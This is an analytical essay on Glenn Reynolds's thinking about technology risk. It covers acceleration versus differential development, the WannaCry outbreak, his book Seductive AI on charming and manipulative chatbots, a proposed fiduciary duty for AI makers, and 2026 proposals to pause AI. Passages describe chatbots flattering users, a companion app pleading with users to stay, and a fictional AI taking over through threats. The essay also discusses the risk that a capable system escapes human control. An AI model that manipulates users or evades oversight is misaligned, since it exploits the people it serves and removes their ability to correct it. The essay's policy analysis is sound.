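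Once a defence is invented, regulators also have to test it, factories have to make it, and people have to learn to use it. If this work takes five of the original ten years and nobody can hurry it, doubling the pace of research shortens the window only to seven and a half years. At 4% a year, the chance of disaster over that window is about 26%, which is higher than at the original pace.

| Pace of research | Length of window | Yearly risk | Chance of disaster |
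|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 2% | 18% |
| Doubled | 5 years | 2% | 10% |
| Doubled, with more risk each year | 5 years | 4% | 18% |
| Doubled, with more risk each year and slow institutions | 7.5 years | 4% | 26% |

Speed helps when it shortens the window by more than it raises the yearly risk. When institutions are slow, doubling the pace of research cuts the window by only a quarter, so the yearly risk can rise by about a third before the benefit disappears.

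Covid-19 suggests that institutions can account for a large part of the delay. In January 2020 Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, well inside Reynolds's 30 days. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, after large trials. Reynolds could fairly answer that some of the delay was a choice, and that quicker trials would be another kind of "faster". But quicker trials would require institutional reform rather than faster laboratories.

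The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws a related distinction between two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A "state risk" comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A "step risk" comes from making a particular transition, such as crossing a minefield, and going faster does not necessarily reduce it. In the window argument, the danger from new technology counts as a state risk. That seems reasonable for terrorists waiting for a chance to use an existing weapon, but much less so for a laboratory switching on the first self-replicating machine.

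### Choosing what to speed up

In his *Popular Mechanics* argument, Reynolds treats progress as having a single speed, though in 2003 he had remarked that the choice is not simply between the accelerator and the brake. The futurist Jamais Cascio objected to the same simplification in IEET's *Open the Future* (2004), complaining that some singularity enthusiasts describe technological change as inevitable and people as powerless to affect it.

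Bostrom had already proposed an alternative, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. For biotechnology, this would mean more work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. For nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers can attack. In the calculation above, developing a defence five years sooner or a dangerous invention five years later would halve the window without raising the yearly risk.

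Reynolds already accepts much of this. He endorsed Kurzweil's list of defensive research, which is meant to speed up protection, as is the 30-day vaccine. He disagrees with Bostrom about slowing the dangerous technologies, and can point to the difficulty of enforcing a ban. He can also point out that attack and defence often use the same knowledge. Scientists who want to make a vaccine have to study how the virus infects people, which a weapon maker would also want to know. And planners may back the wrong technology, as Kurzweil would have done if he had staked everything on modelling the brain.

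These replies show that sorting technologies is difficult, but they don't show that everything should go faster. A government can pay for vaccine factories and disease surveillance without banning any research or predicting which virus will come. It can also limit a few things that are plainly more useful for attack, and Reynolds's own rule that replicators should not survive outside the laboratory is one such limit. When the sorting is easy, differential development is a better policy than speeding up everything.

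### Mistakes that nobody survives

Decentralized adaptation requires people to survive their mistakes. The passengers on Flight 93 knew what to do because three other planes had already crashed. The attack killed thousands of people, but millions survived to learn from it. People cannot adapt this way to a technology if the first mistake with it kills everyone.

People who raise this objection don't necessarily dislike technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known people warning that AI could destroy humanity, grew up among supporters of technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. Reynolds's stories about exaggerated fears would have been familiar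 to him. But those stories are about technologies whose failures left survivors, so they cannot show how trial and error would work if a failure left no survivors.

The problem gets worse as more people become able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a million people could each make a weapon that would end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 63% a year. The decency of the other 999,999 helps only if they can stop the attack or survive it.

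Reynolds's best answer is that central control can also produce a fatal mistake, which everyone then makes at once. A government that bans the wrong research might leave the whole world without a defence. If many laboratories work independently, it is more likely that one of them has prepared for the right threat. This is a good argument for having many defenders, but it does not require giving everybody the weapon. In 2003, Reynolds did consider licences for the riskiest devices.

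### A test from computer attacks

In 2005 Reynolds gave the fight against computer viruses as an example of private defence. A program called WannaCry put that defence to a hard test in May 2017, when it locked the files on more than 200,000 computers for ransom within a few days and disrupted hospitals across England. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, using a tool that the US National Security Agency had built in secret and that others had stolen and published.

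Much of this fits *An Army of Davids*. The government lost its monopoly on the tool, and nobody outside the agency could repair the flaw while the agency kept it secret. On the first day of the outbreak, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. Without direction from any central plan, he registered the address to study the attack and found that this stopped most of the spread.

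But the better defence was a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier, in March, for every version of Windows it still supported. Many organisations running those versions had not installed it.

Faster research would not have gotten their updates installed or their old machines replaced. The delay looks much more like a case of slow institutions, the last row of the table, than of a missing invention.

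Computer attacks are also a fairly easy test of decentralized adaptation. A company that loses its files can often restore them from a backup, and other companies can learn from what went wrong. An engineered virus that spread from person to person would leave far less time to learn.

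## 2026: Seductive AI and the proposals to slow AI down

Reynolds revisited Kurzweil's forecasts in a February 2026 essay for his Substack newsletter. In the excerpt on HotAir, *Is The Singularity Here?*, he writes that nanotechnology's promises are "not coming true nearly as quickly as hoped", while AI has gone further than anyone expected, except possibly Kurzweil.

Joy, with whom Reynolds had quarreled, thought assemblers would probably arrive by about 2020. Hardly any of the harm or cures expected from them arrived, so a ban on assemblers would have made little difference to either. But Reynolds warned in 2003 that a broad ban would also cover high-precision chip making, which would probably have slowed AI by accident.

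Reynolds also writes that people have "arguably" already battled "genetically enhanced super pathogens", made in Chinese laboratories with American money. He evidently means the virus that causes Covid-19. American grants paid for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, but nobody has shown that this work produced the virus. Many virologists think it reached people through animals sold at a market, and intelligence agencies are divided on its origin.

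If Reynolds is right about the virus, the Asilomar rules are a weaker example of self-regulation than he thought, because the National Institutes of Health, which issued them, also funded some of the Wuhan research. He could answer that Chinese secrecy prevented the scrutiny by colleagues that makes soft law work. That is a fair answer, but it means that one secretive country with a good laboratory can undermine the protection soft law gives everyone else.

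### Charm without intellect

Reynolds's *Seductive AI* begins with the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, according to Jeffrey Folks's review in the University Bookman. In the film, an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world through threats. Reynolds thinks a machine might take over more easily through "cuteness, or sexiness, or simply friendliness".

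Michael Rosen's *Review of Seductive AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) sorts the book's examples into sex robots, digital companions and chatbots that flatter their users. Each offers something people want from one another, and offers it more reliably. A companion app, for example, never gets bored or takes offence. Reynolds predicts that sex robots more attractive than any human would "virtually end humanity as we know it in a couple of generations", because people would stop having children. This is a guess about machines that barely exist, and birth rates in rich countries were falling long before anyone could buy a sex robot.

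None of this requires the machine to be clever, or even to have a mind. Reynolds says a chatbot "doesn't think at all" and only mimics traits that people value, because its makers programmed it to. He told The Blaze, in *People are 'losing contact with objective reality,' warns Glenn 'Instapundit' Reynolds*, that "raw brain power" is not the best way to manipulate people. A hostile blog post, *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed*, quotes the last line of his February essay, where he writes that bots "don't have to be brilliant" because people are easy to fool.

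In 2003, Reynolds had already disputed Joy's fear that machines would outcompete humanity because they were more intelligent. He said it was "not obvious" that intelligence had much to do with world domination, since the people then ruling the world had not gained power by being clever. He cited James Branch Cabell's novel *Jurgen*, whose hero, proud of his own intelligence, meets the being who made the universe and finds that being rather slow-witted.

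In 2003 this was a reason to worry less, because a superintelligent machine might be as powerless as a clever professor. By 2026 the same premise had become a reason to worry more, because a machine might gain power without being superintelligent. The early version has a weakness: rulers are about as intelligent as the people they rule, so comparing them is little help in predicting what a very large gap would do. Joy was worried about a gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees, and humans decide where chimpanzees may live. The argument in *Seductive AI* avoids this weakness because it depends only on people responding to charm, not on a gap in intelligence.

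The book fits less well with *An Army of Davids*, in which Reynolds portrays ordinary people as good at noticing new dangers and adjusting to them. He told The Blaze that a recurring theme of the newer book is that "the machines get better and people stay about the same", and he described people's ability to see through manipulation as "a flat line". If that is true, people will not adapt to this danger on their own, and faster progress will widen the gap between machines' ability to manipulate and people's ability to see through it.

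When Reynolds described the danger to The Blaze, his evidence was individual cases, such as women who marry their "AI boyfriends". He said there were just enough of them that nobody could dismiss the idea as ridiculous. Such cases show that some people are susceptible, but they don't show how many, or whether a chatbot could sway a whole society.

Reynolds still uses AI. In August 2026 he asked the chatbot Grok to read his newspaper archive and suggest a column. Welborn (2026) excerpted the experiment for HotAir in *In Which I Am Replaced By A Robot. Maybe*. Among other ideas, Grok suggested an attack on democratic socialists because it matched a column he had written in July.

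### A duty of loyalty for chatbots

Reynolds's main remedy is to give AI developers a fiduciary duty to their users, an idea taken from the law of trusts and professional relationships. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or trustee, whom another person relies on for superior knowledge or skill. According to the Washington Examiner, developers would have to act in users' interests and in good faith, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences. If a chatbot broke the duty, its maker would be liable "exactly as if" a human employee had done it.

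Suppose a companion app earns money from the hours people spend on it, and its designers have it answer every "good night" with a plea to stay. Under ordinary negligence law, a user who sues has to show that the design caused an injury, such as a lost job. If the company owed her a fiduciary duty, she could argue that it breached that duty as soon as it put its revenue ahead of her sleep. When a fiduciary has profited from a conflict of interest, courts often require it to prove that the dealing was fair.

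The proposal is therefore mainly a form of liability, with some precaution. No company would need permission to release a chatbot, and a court would act only after someone complained, which is close to Thierer's default. But the duty would apply before anyone had proved that chatbots harm their users in general, and in some disputes the company would bear the burden of proof, as under the Wingspread statement.

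In *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson defends the general approach. He argues that legislatures tend to panic about new inventions and write rules that soon go out of date and favour big companies, whereas the old law of fraud, injury and contract adapts case by case. The fiduciary duty Reynolds proposes fits this argument in one respect, since judges developed it over centuries. Folks quotes the Florida Supreme Court's statement in *Quinn v. Phipps* that a fiduciary relationship may be "moral, social, domestic, personal". But declaring every chatbot maker a fiduciary at once would be a much larger step than the rare, modest changes Dickinson favours.

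Folks also asks whether Section 230, the American law that protects websites from suits over what their users post, would protect chatbot makers too. Courts have not settled the question, although a chatbot's words come from the company's own product, not another user. The Blaze mentions a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after confiding in a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's lawsuit against the chatbot's maker go forward under existing law.

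The duty would suit a case like that much better than it suits Reynolds's most dramatic prediction. If millions of people are happier with robots than with spouses, they have no reason to sue, and children who were never born cannot sue. A loyal chatbot might make the problem worse, because it would be better company. Reynolds's second remedy, a cultural shift towards valuing what is distinctively human, is aimed at this kind of harm. He sees the beginnings of that shift in people who deface technology companies' billboards and abuse delivery robots, which Rosen finds "hardly praiseworthy".

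### Applying the 2003 arguments to a pause

A fiduciary duty governs how companies treat users and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A non-exhaustive search of Reynolds's writing found no statement for or against pausing or banning advanced AI. Folks describes him as "no Luddite" and says he does not claim to know how to block AI's harms while keeping its benefits. Applying his 2003 arguments to AI is therefore inference, and he might reject the conclusions.

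The best-known proposal for a pause is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to The Guardian (2023), but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, said the companies were in a "race to the bottom".

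By 2026 the idea had reached Congress. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cites the 2023 letter and a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

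The problem Reynolds identified with definitions applies to both the letter and the call for a prohibition. Nobody knows exactly how powerful a model will be before training it, so "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to enforce in advance. A regulator can measure the computing power used in training, but better methods keep increasing what the same amount of computing power can achieve. A ban on superintelligence faces the same dilemma as a ban on assemblers, because a narrow ban would leave the preceding research legal and a broad one could cover products people already use.

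Reynolds's worry about bureaucracy is weaker here in one respect. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a licensing office with a high threshold could leave nearly every other researcher alone. But proposals for a pause are seldom that narrow. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that the data centre moratorium would last until Congress had also passed laws on electricity prices, job losses and union labour, among other things. Many politicians would rather target data centres than the technology inside them. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that when Axios asked in August about Sanders's idea of halting AI itself, Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data centre bill and declined to comment on Sanders's idea.

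### Buildings that are hard to hide

Reynolds thought nanotechnology research would be easy to conceal, unlike a nuclear programme, which needs enrichment plants. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because its data centres fill enormous buildings and draw as much electricity as a city. Asterisk calls them "visible, literally concrete structures".

Outsiders can even estimate the computing capacity of data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI sites has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Opponents of the moratorium accept that data centers matter. Koopman and Frazier (2026) object in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI".

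Governments can also act quickly against the companies. Masnick (2026) recounts in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that in June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut off access to them. That stopped people from using finished models, but a halt to training would be harder to check, because a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with enrichment plants, which can make fuel for power stations or bombs, and they deal with it by going inside.

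Visibility also weakens Reynolds's claim that a ban has to be perfect. Suppose a leading company needs three months to train a model, and an underground project has 1% as many chips. With the same methods, the project would need 25 years. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the project could wait three years and then finish in about eleven months. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that an imperfect ban could still delay a dangerous system by several years.

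It could not delay one forever. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers running a model, but training gets cheaper too, and eventually a project small enough to hide could do what now takes a giant site. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that researchers could keep improving their methods during a pause on computing power, and that they might then advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

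Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are even harder to control. An underground project can start from one and skip most of the training. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American systems. No government can recall the copies, so a ban would have to stop a dangerous model before its developer released it.

That makes China's agreement essential, and Reynolds's history of the 1972 biological weapons treaty is most relevant here. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies could catch up and then lead. The gap in computing power suggests that America could keep its lead through a short pause, but not a long one. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. An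 agreement to limit data centres would at least give inspectors something to count, which the 1972 treaty did not.

### The case for slowing down and Thierer's reply

Someone who thinks an AI disaster is unlikely can still want to slow AI down if they believe that a very capable system might escape human control, that nobody could undo this, and that researchers don't yet know how to rule it out. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Several researchers still at the two companies said they were worried too. Merchant himself thinks AI will not exterminate anyone. The researchers are giving opinions rather than measurements, but they know the systems well and would lose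 work in a pause.

A rough calculation shows why even a small risk of extinction could justify delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A one-year delay would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, even without counting future generations.

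Reynolds could use the same arithmetic against a pause. If stopping the careful companies let a careless one get ahead, and this raised the chance of extinction by 0.075 of a percentage point, the pause would do twice as much harm as the delay alone. So the argument depends on whether a particular pause would make the first very powerful systems safer. The LessWrong post says a pause "only works if we use it to actually do safety work", and its author, who favours doing something, doubts that people would.

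Libertarians mostly rejected the 2023 letter at once. Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, argued that people advance by trial and error and would do so with AI. Thierer replied in more detail in the Technology Liberation Front's *On “Pausing” AI* (2023). With Brent Orrell and Chris Messerole, he argued that new AI systems would take years to be developed and adopted, which leaves time for existing law to work. In their view, civil rights and consumer protection law already cover these systems, agencies can recall defective products, and courts can develop new rules as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". Thierer also endorsed an editorial in which Bloomberg's editors saw little harm in a brief pause but expected it to grow into a general opposition to progress.

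This argument holds up fairly well as a reply to the letter. Six months without anything stronger than GPT-4 would have achieved little, and the letter included no detailed way to check that laboratories complied. The argument is less convincing against a pause on the systems of 2026. In a 2022 essay, Thierer wrote that most experts saw no possibility of machines matching human knowledge any time soon, and AI has since advanced much faster than that. His remedies also depend on being able to recall a faulty product, which an agency can do with a car but not with a model that thousands of strangers have already copied.
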